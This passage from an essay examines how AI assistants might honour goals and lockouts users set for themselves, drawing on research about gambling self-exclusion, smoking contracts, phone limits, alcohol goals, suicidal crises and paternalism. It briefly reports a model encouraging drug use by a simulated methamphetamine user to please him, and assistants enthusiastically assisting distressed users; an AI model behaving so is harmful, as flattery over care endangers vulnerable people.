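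OpenAI has reasons to be cautious. The assistant can't always tell a craving from a real change of mind, and it may not know who wrote the instruction. A controlling partner with access to someone's phone could save "never help me look for a flat, even if I ask". A developer might also worry that a model trained to disregard its current user in one situation will do so in others. Infobae reports that the same revision of the document added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

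A delay that the user has asked for resolves much of this problem. The model doesn't have to work out what Daniel "really" wants, because he told it, and he waits at most a day to get what he now asks for. A day could still be too long for someone trying to leave a violent home, so developers should let users bind themselves only on a few things, such as bets, purchases and time in an app. No binding should block a request for help or safety information.

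OpenAI's rules also seem to allow stronger bindings in specialised products. The 2025 version gives developers' instructions more authority than users'. A company that used OpenAI's model to build an app for recovering gamblers could therefore make "no betting tips" its own instruction, and nothing Daniel typed on Saturday would override it. He would bind himself by choosing the app, but he would need to know in advance that he might want it, and he could still open a different assistant.

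### The Nineteenth-Century Russian

A stronger binding needs some justification for letting what Daniel wants on Tuesday override what he wants on Saturday. One of Parfit's cases in *Reasons and Persons* seems to provide it. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He regards his ideals as so essential to him that, if he loses them, he wants her to think of him as having ceased to exist.

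In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel that she can't. She made the promise to the young man, and the man now asking is in some sense someone else, so he can't release her from it.

If this reasoning applied to Daniel, an assistant could refuse him on Saturday because it had made its commitment to someone else, the Daniel of Tuesday. But if the earlier and later selves are like different people, it is harder to justify letting the earlier one run the later one's life. The young Russian can at least say that the peasants have a claim to the land, whereas Daniel's instruction mainly concerns his own money and evenings. And if Tuesday's Daniel and Saturday's are the same person, he would ordinarily be free to change his mind.

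The two cases also differ in how long the change lasts. On any day in his fifties, the Russian would say he wants to keep the land. His wife has to choose between two settled outlooks, and she has little reason to prefer one just because it came first. Daniel, like Watson's gambler, will think differently by the next morning, so the assistant can give his calm view more weight without a theory of separate selves.

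The justification for binding Daniel is therefore that his calm judgments agree with one another, and it lapses if they stop agreeing. Suppose that after two years he has thought for several weeks about joining his colleagues' £5 sweepstake on a horse race, and still wants to on a quiet Wednesday morning. He may be making a mistake, but he is now more like the middle-aged Russian, except that there are no peasants whose interests are at stake. An assistant should let him change the instruction, and two rules would allow for this. Daniel could tighten the instruction at once, but loosening it would take effect only after a delay. Every few months, at a time of day when he doesn't usually gamble, the assistant would ask whether he wanted to keep it. Psychiatric advance directives, in which patients say beforehand how they want doctors to treat them in a crisis, raise the same problem with more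 at stake.

### Smokers who put up their own money

Giné and colleagues tested one of the stricter forms of self-binding with a bank on the island of Mindanao. Smokers who signed a contract opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and could deposit more but withdraw nothing for six months. They got their money back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine. If they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave the money to charity. The average signer deposited about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

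Only 83 of the 781 smokers who got the offer signed, or 11%, and 66% of those who signed failed to quit. Even so, in a surprise test after 12 months, when nobody had money at stake, the group that got the offer was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers treated people they couldn't test. In the control group, 8.9% to 14.7% had quit.

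It isn't clear that the contract did all of this. In the largest of the trial's three rounds, 18.7% of those tested in the group offered the contract passed after a year, compared with 13.7% in the control group. The reported percentages imply that only about nine of the 59 who passed in the offered group had signed. Even if none of the nine would have quit without the contract, they account for less than 3 points of the 5-point difference. The rest would have to be chance or an effect on people who turned the contract down. Giné and colleagues raise the second possibility, since hearing about the contract might make quitting seem more feasible.

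A bank employee also visited most signers every week to collect deposits. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises trials of anti-poverty programmes, notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money rather than the visits. Smokers seemed to value the visits, or at least the convenience, since about 12% signed when the offer included visits, compared with 4% when people had to take their deposits to a branch.

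The trial also tested something closer to a reminder by giving another group pocket-sized cards with pictures of the damage smoking does, such as a blackened lung. Over 99% accepted a card, but a year later only 6% were actively using it to avoid smoking, and the researchers found little evidence that the cards made anyone quit. An assistant's reminder might do better, because it would use the person's own words and come when they asked for help with a lapse.

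Low take-up is a common problem. According to *Evaluation of combined financial incentives and deposit contract intervention for smoking cessation*, deposit contracts work on average, but people seem reluctant to risk their own money. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues found high take-up of contracts for going to the gym among 1,248 people. They also found that the contracts increased attendance, but that some of the take-up reflected mistaken beliefs and unreliable judgments of what a contract was worth. An assistant that offered a lockout in a cheerful pop-up would probably sign up some people who neither needed nor wanted one. Asking users to confirm on another day, before the lockout began, would catch some of these mistakes.

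### Phone limits that people set themselves

Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The app also let some of them set daily time limits on other apps. They were neither required nor paid to set limits, but 89% of them set limits tight enough to affect their use. Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits spent 22 minutes a day less, or 16%, on social media, browsers and YouTube than people who couldn't. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

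If people had kept to the limits they set, they would have saved much more time, about 53 minutes a day across all their apps. Most could get extra time when they reached a limit, and many took it. About half of the time they saved on the targeted apps went to other apps on the same phone.

People with access to limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep over their phones. Their overall wellbeing rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The researchers paid another group to cut down, and that group used the targeted apps 56 minutes less a day and its wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. So an assistant could help people keep to a limit without noticeably improving their lives, at least over a few weeks. The surveys also helped people choose limits that matched their own idea of ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues think the limit feature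 alone would probably have achieved less.

The experiment also varied what happened when people reached a limit, which is directly relevant to Mowshowitz's proposal. Some could extend the limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Allcott and colleagues haven't yet reported which version worked best. They expect that even a short wait can help if temptation fades quickly, but that a limit nobody can relax may lead people to abandon the tool. Most built-in phone limits, including Apple's and Google's, let people override them immediately.

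A softer device also had mixed results. *From Distraction to Dedication* (Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell, 2025) studied an app that rewards university students for staying off their phones in class. Students who used it focused better and attended more, but they also spent less time studying outside class. Their grades improved slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. A rubric that counted only minutes off the phone would have missed the lost study time.

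### Gamblers who ban themselves

Gambling provides the longest record of people asking a business to refuse them later. Under *self-exclusion*, a gambler tells a casino or betting site to turn them away for a set period. Since 2019, Swedes have been able to use a service called Spelpaus to exclude themselves from all licensed gambling in the country at once. In *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, Håkansson and Komzia (2023) surveyed 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year and found that 9% had excluded themselves.

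Many people gamble despite the ban. In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, a survey of online gamblers in Sweden, 38% of those who had excluded themselves had gambled anyway. The same paper cites a review of older schemes, in which 8% to 55% of people who had banned themselves from casinos went back to them, and 12% to 75% gambled somewhere else. *Self-exclusion from gambling*, a critical review, cites a study of people under lifetime bans. After an average of about six years, only 13% hadn't gambled at all.

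That last figure may make the bans look worse than they are, because someone who bought a single lottery ticket in six years could count as having gambled. Other measures are more encouraging. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review of the evidence, describes a study in which people had fewer symptoms of problem gambling six months after excluding themselves. The improvement was smaller among the fifth who had tried to break the ban. But people tend to ban themselves when their problems are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway.

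The review also describes a scheme covering many venues, where about a third of members broke the ban. Those who kept to it said they did so mainly because they feared the embarrassment of being caught by staff. A person alone with an assistant has nobody to be embarrassed in front of, which is one reason to involve someone like Daniel's sister.

Some countries let people other than the gambler start a ban. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* explains that Swiss casinos can exclude someone if the casino or relatives think their gambling is out of control. Germany has a similar provision, and *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* points out that people with a gambling disorder make too little use of voluntary bans. These bans can be stronger than anything a gambler would choose, but they aren't self-binding,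 as Daniel's arrangement is, because he chose to give his sister his key.

In *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, an interview study, people who had used Spelpaus reported major benefits, though breaking the ban remained a problem. Some had signed up partly to show their families that they were serious. Interviewees also wanted clearer obstacles to gambling again once a ban ended, which suggests that a lockout shouldn't simply expire.

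An assistant has much less power to stop Daniel from betting than a national register does. If it refuses to give him tips, he can find some in a minute with a search engine and place the bet himself. This makes a lockout less worrying, since it takes so little away from him, but also less useful. The assistant may do more good by helping him on Tuesday to join the register, ask his bank to block payments to betting companies, and decide what to tell his sister than by refusing him tips on Saturday.

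### Users who don't want to stop

All of this assumes the user has asked for help. Frankfurt's willing addict hasn't, and neither have many ordinary people with harmful habits. About 27% of the smokers who were offered the contract didn't say they wanted to quit at some point in their lives. In the phone experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day to phone use for 22% of participants. An assistant that assumed every smoker or heavy phone user secretly wanted to quit would often be wrong.

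Users who don't want to quit may still have other goals. A man who enjoys drinking and intends to continue might want never to drive afterwards, or to keep Sundays clear for his children. An assistant can help him with these goals, answer his questions about his liver honestly, and tell him what it would recommend. It shouldn't assume he wants to stop and hold him to that, or encourage his drinking to please him, as the model encouraged drug use by Pedro, the simulated methamphetamine user.

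### Goals of cutting down

Moderation goals are harder to judge. Suppose Ruth, who drinks a bottle of wine most nights, writes "no more than two glasses on weeknights". This might be a sound first step by someone who would never have agreed to quit entirely. It might also be a rationalization, driven by addiction, for continuing to drink, and she may not know which it is.

Results from alcohol treatment count against rejecting her goal outright, though they don't settle the matter for her. In a large British trial with 742 patients, just over half said at the start that they wanted to abstain, and the rest preferred to drink less. Adamson, Heather and colleagues (2010) found in *Initial Preference for Drinking Goal in the Treatment of Alcohol Problems* that those who wanted to abstain did better, more clearly after three months than after 12. Nearly all of their advantage came from more days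 without alcohol. Patients also tended to succeed in the way they had chosen, by abstaining or by drinking without problems.

The patients chose their own goals, so those who chose abstinence may have differed in ways that affected the results. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but there are few. In *Controlled drinking* (2021), Henssler, Müller and colleagues combined 22 studies with 4,204 patients. The five randomised trials among them showed no significant difference between treatment aimed at abstinence and treatment aimed at controlled drinking, but the estimate was so imprecise that either treatment could be much better.

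Abstinence isn't always the safer goal in the short term, either. People who drink heavily every day can have seizures if they stop suddenly. If Ruth had written "I'm stopping tonight, don't let me talk myself out of it", the assistant should have told her to speak to a doctor first instead of holding her to it.

Moderation does have a practical weakness, because people can come to treat a limit as an allowance. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, an essay on several experiments, describes one in which people set themselves a time limit for an online task. Those who had to choose a very low limit spent less time than people with no limit. The essay warns that people who choose the most time they would be willing to spend may spend more. The warning may not carry over to drinking, since the tasks took about five minutes and limits reduced use in the much longer phone experiment. But it would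 be worth asking Ruth whether two glasses is what she wants to drink or the most she could accept.

She could also decide in advance what would show that the goal isn't working. The assistant might ask her about this when she saves the goal, and she might add, "If I go over on more than four weeknights in a month, ask me about stopping altogether." In the first month she goes over on six and says that work was unusually bad. The assistant can sympathise about work, but it should still ask her about stopping.

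## Crises, where goals and judgment change within hours

Daniel and Ruth could plan for a craving because they knew roughly what it would make them want. A suicidal crisis, mania or psychosis can also change what people believe about themselves, and so what they would approve of after thinking it over.

Suppose Marta, who has bipolar disorder, saves the goal "help me keep my mornings for painting and see my sister on Sundays". One night, severely depressed, she writes that she has thought it through, that her family would be better off without her, and that the assistant should stop mentioning her sister. She means it, but two days later the message horrifies her. During a manic week, she asks just as sincerely for help resigning from her job and putting her savings into a gallery. If the assistant asked whether she endorsed these wishes on reflection, she would say yes both times, but her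 answers would reveal little about what she will want once the episode has passed.

### How quickly suicidal thoughts change

Most research on suicidal thoughts has relied on people looking back over a month or a year, which hides changes within a day. Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, used phones to ask people to rate their suicidal thoughts up to four times a day. They followed 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year for 28 days, and 36 psychiatric inpatients during hospital stays that averaged ten days. In the first group 29% of ratings, and in the second 28%, differed by at least a standard deviation from the previous one, given a few hours earlier. Nearly everyone had at least one change that large.

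Hopelessness, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden rose and fell with suicidal thoughts, but they poorly predicted how those thoughts would change over the next few hours. An assistant that detected Marta's loneliness at noon would still have little basis for predicting any suicidal thoughts that evening.

In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues surveyed 105 people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week, sometimes every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. The estimated duration of severe suicidal desire fell from 9.5 hours with surveys spaced hours apart to 1.4 hours with the ten-minute surveys. A person's current intent to act helped predict their later intent for only two to three hours, so an assistant that judged the risk at nine in the evening should ask again by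 midnight.

The peaks were short, but the typical participant had had suicidal thoughts on 1,825 days of their life, equivalent to five full years. Even so, 78 of the 105 participants rated their intent at zero more often than at any other level. Someone who is calm in the afternoon may still be in danger, but strong intent on one night is a poor guide to what they usually want.

People have some idea of how suicidal they will be the next day. In *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024) had 94 adults predict each night how strong their desire to kill themselves would be the next day. Participants guessed too high on 37% of days, too low on 27%, and correctly on the rest, and most errors were small. If Marta writes that tomorrow will be just as bad, an assistant can tell her that people in her position are more often too pessimistic than too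 hopeful, but it shouldn't promise her a better day.

These studies are about suicidal thoughts, but mania usually lasts for days or weeks, so a 24-hour delay like Daniel's could end while Marta was still sure about the gallery.

### Decision-making capacity

Doctors and courts deal with changing judgment by using the concept of *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso described these four abilities in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) lists questions that doctors can use to assess these abilities. The table applies the four to Marta's decision to stop taking her medication.

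| Ability | What Marta has to do | What a text conversation can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating a choice | State a decision without constantly reversing it | Reversals outside the chat |
| Understanding | Explain in her own words what the medication does and what could happen without it | Whether she is repeating what the assistant just told her |
| Appreciation | Recognise that these facts apply to her | Whether her account of her health is accurate |
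| Reasoning | Compare the options and give reasons for her choice | Whether drink, lack of sleep or another person is influencing her |

Someone in a manic episode might explain the risk of relapse perfectly but say it no longer applies to her because she is cured. She understands the risk but doesn't appreciate that she still faces it. An assistant that only checked whether she knew the facts would miss the problem.

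Capacity applies to one decision at a time. Marta might be unable to decide about her medication on a day when she can decide whom to call. A diagnosis alone doesn't show whether someone has capacity. Appelbaum reports that roughly half of patients hospitalized with an acute episode of schizophrenia are impaired in at least one of the abilities, compared with 20% to 25% of those admitted with depression. Milder depression may not impair capacity at all. An assistant shouldn't discount what Marta says just because its memory mentions bipolar disorder.

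An alarming choice does not prove that someone lacks capacity. Appelbaum discusses a 75-year-old woman who refuses to have a gangrenous leg amputated because, she says, she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. She seems depressed and has become more confused over the past year. He would still consider her competent if she showed all four abilities required for capacity, but to a relatively high standard because her life is at stake.

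Even doctors find these judgments difficult. In one study that Appelbaum cites, five doctors watched videos of capacity assessments and judged who was competent. Their agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving doctors specific legal standards raised it to 0.46. A judge model reading a transcript has less information than they had, since it can't see the person or ask a relative what she is usually like.

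An assistant can do most of what a crisis requires without deciding whether the user has capacity. It can refuse to help with self-harm and ask Marta whether she is safe. Capacity matters more if the assistant is going to set aside a new instruction because it believes she is unwell. Appelbaum advises doctors to assess a patient on at least two occasions, where possible, before concluding that the patient lacks capacity. An assistant could similarly save Marta's new goal as a draft and ask about it again on another day, without telling her that her judgment is impaired.

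### Instructions that hold during illness

Some people want stronger protection from decisions they make while ill. In a psychiatric *self-binding directive*, a patient agrees in advance to hospital admission or treatment that they may refuse during a later episode. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, an interview study from Germany, the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives.

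*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% thought it was a good idea to have a statement that others would respect even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, and 10% thought it was a bad idea.

The researchers then studied the reasons given by 565 respondents, about a third of whom had been detained in hospital under mental health law. Among those in favour, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that they wanted to die only when they were in a depressive state. Another, who already had such an arrangement with mental health staff, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

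Of the 65 opponents, 26 believed their thinking was still valid when they were unwell. One enjoyed being manic, felt productive, and expected no psychiatrist to accept this. Half the opponents raised practical concerns, such as a plan going out of date. One respondent had a controlling family and feared being bound by a directive forever.

The survey is good evidence that many people with bipolar disorder would choose to be bound. It can't give the exact proportion, because the invitation went to a charity's mailing list, only 5.6% of those on it completed a questionnaire, and the question began by mentioning that some people think the idea is good. Most respondents were probably fairly well when they answered, so, as with the recovered anorexia patients, the survey mainly records what people think of their ill selves when they are well.

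The respondents were also thinking of directives that clinicians would carry out. Gergel and colleagues found that most assumed the directive would apply only once the person's capacity was impaired. An assistant is badly placed to judge when that has happened, so a directive addressed to an assistant should cover much less than one addressed to a hospital.

### Safety plans

A *safety plan* is a better model for an assistant because it doesn't depend on a finding of incapacity. It is a short list, in the patient's own words, of coping strategies and sources of support to use before or during a suicidal crisis. The patient writes it with a clinician, usually starting with personal warning signs and ending with ways to make their surroundings safer.

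The best-known evidence comes from a 2018 study in which Barbara Stanley and colleagues followed 1,640 patients from emergency departments for US veterans. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* reports that patients who received a safety plan and follow-up phone calls were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour over the next six months than those who received usual care. The rates were 3.0% and 5.3%, so if the plans and calls caused the difference, they prevented suicidal behaviour in about one patient in 44. But the departments weren't randomly assigned to offer them and may have differed in other ways.

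*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that followed 655 people at risk of suicide for a year after their release from two American jails. Everyone received monitoring and emergency referrals, and about half also made a safety plan with a clinician, who then phoned them. The researchers counted suicide attempts, preparations, related hospital stays and deaths as "suicide events". The safety-plan group had 1.82 events per person per year, 42% fewer than the 3.11 in the other group.

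In the trial's raw counts, about the same share of each group had no events (45.3% with a plan and 46.6% without), but only 3.5% of the group with plans had ten or more, compared with 8.6% of the others. The plans may therefore have prevented repeated events more than first ones. The severity of suicidal thoughts didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a developer who judged a similar feature only by how people felt could miss a large reduction in these events.

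*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports that, across studies of adults, safety planning reduces suicide attempts and deaths by a combined 43%, but that the evidence for young people is more limited. In both the veterans' study and the jail trial, a person phoned the patients afterwards, so neither study shows what a plan would achieve if it were only stored in an assistant.

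### A crisis plan for an assistant

Marta could write her plan with her psychiatrist during a good month and give the assistant a copy. It might look like this:

| Part | What Marta writes |
|---|---|
| Warning signs | I say everyone would be better off without me. Or I've barely slept for two nights and feel wonderful. |
| What helps | Short messages, the radio, walking the dog. Don't ask me to list reasons to live. |
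| People | My sister Ana, at any hour. Ask whether I've rung her. |
| Professionals | My crisis team. Emergency services if I say I might act. |
| Surroundings | Ask whether Ana is still looking after the things we agreed on. |
| Decisions to hold | Resignation letters, large purchases and new long-term goals. Save my notes and come back to them in two weeks. |

The plan shouldn't include a promise not to attempt suicide. Clinicians once used these "no-suicide contracts", but *Safety Planning*, an article on discharge from psychiatric hospitals, reports no evidence that they work. Patients may also hide suicidal thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician by breaking the contract. For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't present a bad night as a failure to meet Marta's goals.

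Marta also needs a way to cancel the plan. She should be able to add support at any time and to remove Ana immediately, because Ana may have become part of the problem and nobody can take back an alert Ana has read. The hold on big decisions could be harder to lift. If one confirmation the next day were enough, Marta might give it in the middle of a manic episode. She could instead choose in advance to wait two weeks, or to let Ana agree to an earlier release. During the hold, she can still write the resignation letter herself. After two weeks, her own confirmation should be enough to lift it, since she may just want a different job.

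During a crisis, a judge model should grade the assistant on how well it follows this plan, not on whether Marta painted that morning. The developer shouldn't reward a fall in the number of times she mentions suicide, because that number could fall either because she got better or because she stopped telling the assistant how she felt.

### What ChatGPT does in a crisis

NPR (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and to direct people to crisis lines, emergency services or people they trust. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* describes an October 2025 update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that also sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

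The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of test responses that followed OpenAI's own rules rose from 77% to 91% in conversations involving suicide and from 27% to 92% in those involving psychosis. These figures don't show what happened to users afterwards, and OpenAI has since replaced the model they describe.

Long conversations are particularly difficult, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it needed to strengthen its safeguards for them. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which users mentioned being distressed and losing sleep, but the assistant carried on as an enthusiastic collaborator. They argue that current systems have few mechanisms for deliberately changing roles at such a point. The same could easily happen with Marta's gallery, since a request for a business plan gives an assistant plenty of useful work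 to do.

In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI says this work currently focuses on self-harm and harm to others, so it would probably not cover a manic spending plan that involved neither.

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI announced in May 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*), is the feature closest to Marta's plan. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message with the general reason and a suggestion to check in, but no transcript. The user can remove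 the contact at any time.

An alert that takes an hour can still help if a suicidal peak lasts one to three hours, though the contact still has to see the message. The arrangement is also a weak form of self-binding, because the user's earlier choice makes the alert possible but they can still change their settings when the warning arrives.

When NPR looked for the feature in September 2026, the reporter, the editor and several other users they asked had never received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. It also said it was working on bringing the feature to voice conversations.

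A few people ran this test informally, and it didn't cover whether the alerts work. It does show a timing problem. OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when a user seems suicidal, but the user must then choose someone and wait for them to accept. The feature would be more useful if ChatGPT offered it to everyone when they opened an account.

### The cost of false alarms

Most people who write something dark to an assistant aren't about to act on it, so even a good detector will flag many who are in no immediate danger. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does next.

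Asking someone about suicidal thoughts does little harm. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 studies that repeatedly asked people about such thoughts, and found no evidence that the questions systematically worsened their mood or made the thoughts more severe. The participants had agreed to be asked, and a user who keeps getting the question after sharing song lyrics may react differently. But an assistant can usually ask "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" even though some of the users it asks won't be.

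Alerting another person can do much more damage. It might start a family row, reveal something to a controlling partner, or embarrass someone who was writing a story. The user may then stop confiding in the assistant, and if they talk to nobody else, there could be no one left to encourage them to get help. Kivelä and colleagues also found that more people reported suicidal thoughts in brief surveys on their phones than in questionnaires that asked them to look back. Some may have forgotten the thoughts by then, but others may find them easier to admit on a screen, and fear of an alert could make that harder.

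Human review should prevent some mistaken alerts, and leaving out the transcript limits the harm from those that still go out. Marta should also know beforehand what might lead the assistant to contact Ana. That knowledge would let her avoid certain words on a bad night and prevent an alert that might have helped her. But if the rule were secret and she discovered it only when a song lyric set off an alert, she might never tell the assistant anything important again.

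## Limits on self-set goals and who may impose them

Marta helped write her crisis plan, including the parts that override her later wishes, but Nora never agreed to a rule that stops an assistant from setting her a dangerous weight target. A developer who imposes such a rule has to justify it to people who don't want it, and the justification depends partly on how well those people understand what they are choosing.

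### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them. He thinks anyone may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the person alone can judge whether crossing is worth it. Others should then warn them but not stop them, unless they are a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

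The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in "Legal Paternalism" (1971) and *Harm to Self* (1986). *Soft paternalism* permits interference with a choice that endangers the chooser only if the choice might not be informed, voluntary or competent, and allows temporary intervention to find out. *Hard paternalism* permits interference for the person's own good even when the choice is informed, voluntary and competent. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism, and held that the riskier and less reversible a choice is, the more voluntary it has to be before others must respect it.

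The table applies the distinction to three kinds of user.

| User | What soft paternalism supports | What needs a further reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competent adult | Checking that they know the risk | Refusing help after they have understood and decided |
| Minor | Stricter limits on dangerous goals, and a role for parents | Blocking choices that a minor of that age can make safely |
| Adult whose capacity is in doubt | Holding serious, hard-to-reverse steps while someone finds out more | Keeping the hold after the doubt has gone |

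Refusing to help Nora starve is soft paternalism if she doesn't appreciate the danger. If she does, and has the capacity to decide, refusing for her own good is hard paternalism, though mild because nobody forces her to eat. The developer can also refuse because it doesn't want to take part in injuring someone, which isn't paternalistic. A surgeon can decline to amputate a healthy leg for the same reason, without claiming authority over the patient's life. This reason would justify refusing to set Nora's target or coach her to skip meals, but not telling her family or refusing to talk about food.

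Limits are easier to justify for minors than for adults, but minors are difficult to treat as one group. A 16-year-old may be as able as an adult to choose a revision timetable but less able to judge how a crash diet will affect them. Feinberg's sliding standard accounts for this difference better than a single rule for everyone under 18. However, an assistant can rarely determine how mature a user is, so in practice developers use age.

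### Tiers of permitted personalisation

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) propose three tiers of rules for what users may change about a model, in which a lower tier cannot permit what a higher one forbids. The law sets the top tier, which rules out personalising a model to produce child abuse material or incite genocide. Each company sets the second tier, which covers behaviour that is legal but risky or disputed. For example, one company might let users have a far-left or far-right model, while another allows only centrist positions. Users control whatever remains, such as style and reading level.

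The first version of the paper, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), gives more detail on how models should respond. It proposes that models mostly refuse requests that break the first tier, but suggests that a warning, an educational message or an offer of support could be enough at the second. It also acknowledges that the framework doesn't settle which risks belong in which tier, and that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly released model without the restrictions.

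Nora's weight target falls into the first gap. Helping an adult diet is generally legal, so the company decides whether to allow it. On Kirk and colleagues' reading of Mill, personalisation might be acceptable if it harms nobody else, which would leave the target up to Nora. Their examples of unacceptable personalisation mostly concern harm to other people, and they don't assume that a personalised model will give users what they would endorse on reflection.

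OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has a similar structure but assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority. Neither developers nor users can override the highest level, *root*, while context alone can override the lowest, *guideline*. The rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm is at root level. But an example in which a user asks how to starve herself without others noticing appears in a section at *user* level, which users can explicitly override.

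OpenAI also writes that personalisation in ChatGPT should never override anything ranked above a guideline. A saved goal is both an explicit instruction and a kind of personalisation, so it isn't clear which rule applies. The root rule on self-harm would presumably still cover dangerous starvation. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision left this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

### Four kinds of limit

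A *fixed limit* applies to everyone, like the minimum food allowance in the dieting app that Eikey and colleagues described. It protects even people whose problem nobody has noticed. But it is wrong for some unusual users, such as a patient on a very restrictive diet under a doctor's supervision. Users can also get around it by giving false measurements or presenting the request as fiction. Companies can abuse fixed limits by banning whole subjects to protect themselves from lawsuits, which could leave a suicidal user with nobody to talk to at night.

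A *risk-triggered limit* applies only when something suggests danger. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they have lost their job, can't pay the rent, and want to know where to buy rope. The model should express concern and suggest help instead of naming a shop. In another, a user feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants to fly to Iceland tomorrow. The model should encourage them to rest and talk to someone they trust. These limits can protect people who would never have asked for them. But the model can misjudge the risk, because someone who has lost their home may need rope to tie a mattress to a car, and someone in real danger may ask about rope without mentioning their troubles.

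A user who knows what triggers the limit can avoid saying it, and a company can use the search for risk as an excuse to build health profiles. But if the trigger were hidden and an assistant quietly gave vaguer answers because it suspected an eating disorder, users would have good reason to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. OpenAI doesn't want users to have to wonder about this, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.

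A *user-set limit*, such as Daniel's ban on betting tips, protects people from lapses they can foresee. It doesn't help users who don't think they have a problem or never open the settings. A user can evade it by opening another assistant, and someone else with access to the user's phone can set it without consent. It can also apply too broadly, so OpenAI adds an exception to its example of the user who didn't want to order sweets on impulse. According to Clubic, the model should still order cupcakes for their child's class without checking first.

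Mill gives a reason to let users eventually remove limits they set for themselves. He wanted society to leave people's private choices alone, but he thought it shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery, because the contract gives up the freedom that would justify respecting the choice. A two-week hold on resignation letters gives up far less freedom, but a lock the user could never remove would raise the same objection.

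A *third-party limit* is set by someone other than the user, such as a parent or clinician. A dietitian might know that calorie counts make a patient worse and ask an app to hide them, which is more reliable than using an automated detector. If the patient is a competent adult, the clinician should need their agreement. Parents can set limits without their child's agreement, but this fails children whose parents endanger them. A parent could use the controls to stop a teenager from asking about abuse at home, so no parent should be able to switch off access to crisis help.

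Children can evade these limits by lying about their age. In its guidance on teenagers, OpenAI describes parental controls and content protections for users who say at sign-up that they are under 18. The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, dangerous substances, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. A 15-year-old who enters a false birth year would miss the protections that depend on it.

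### What a risk flag can justify

Suppose 10,000 users set weight-loss goals and 2% of them, or 200 people, have an eating disorder. A company builds a detector with a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the users who have an eating disorder. Its *specificity* is 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the other users unflagged.

| | Eating disorder | No eating disorder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
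| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

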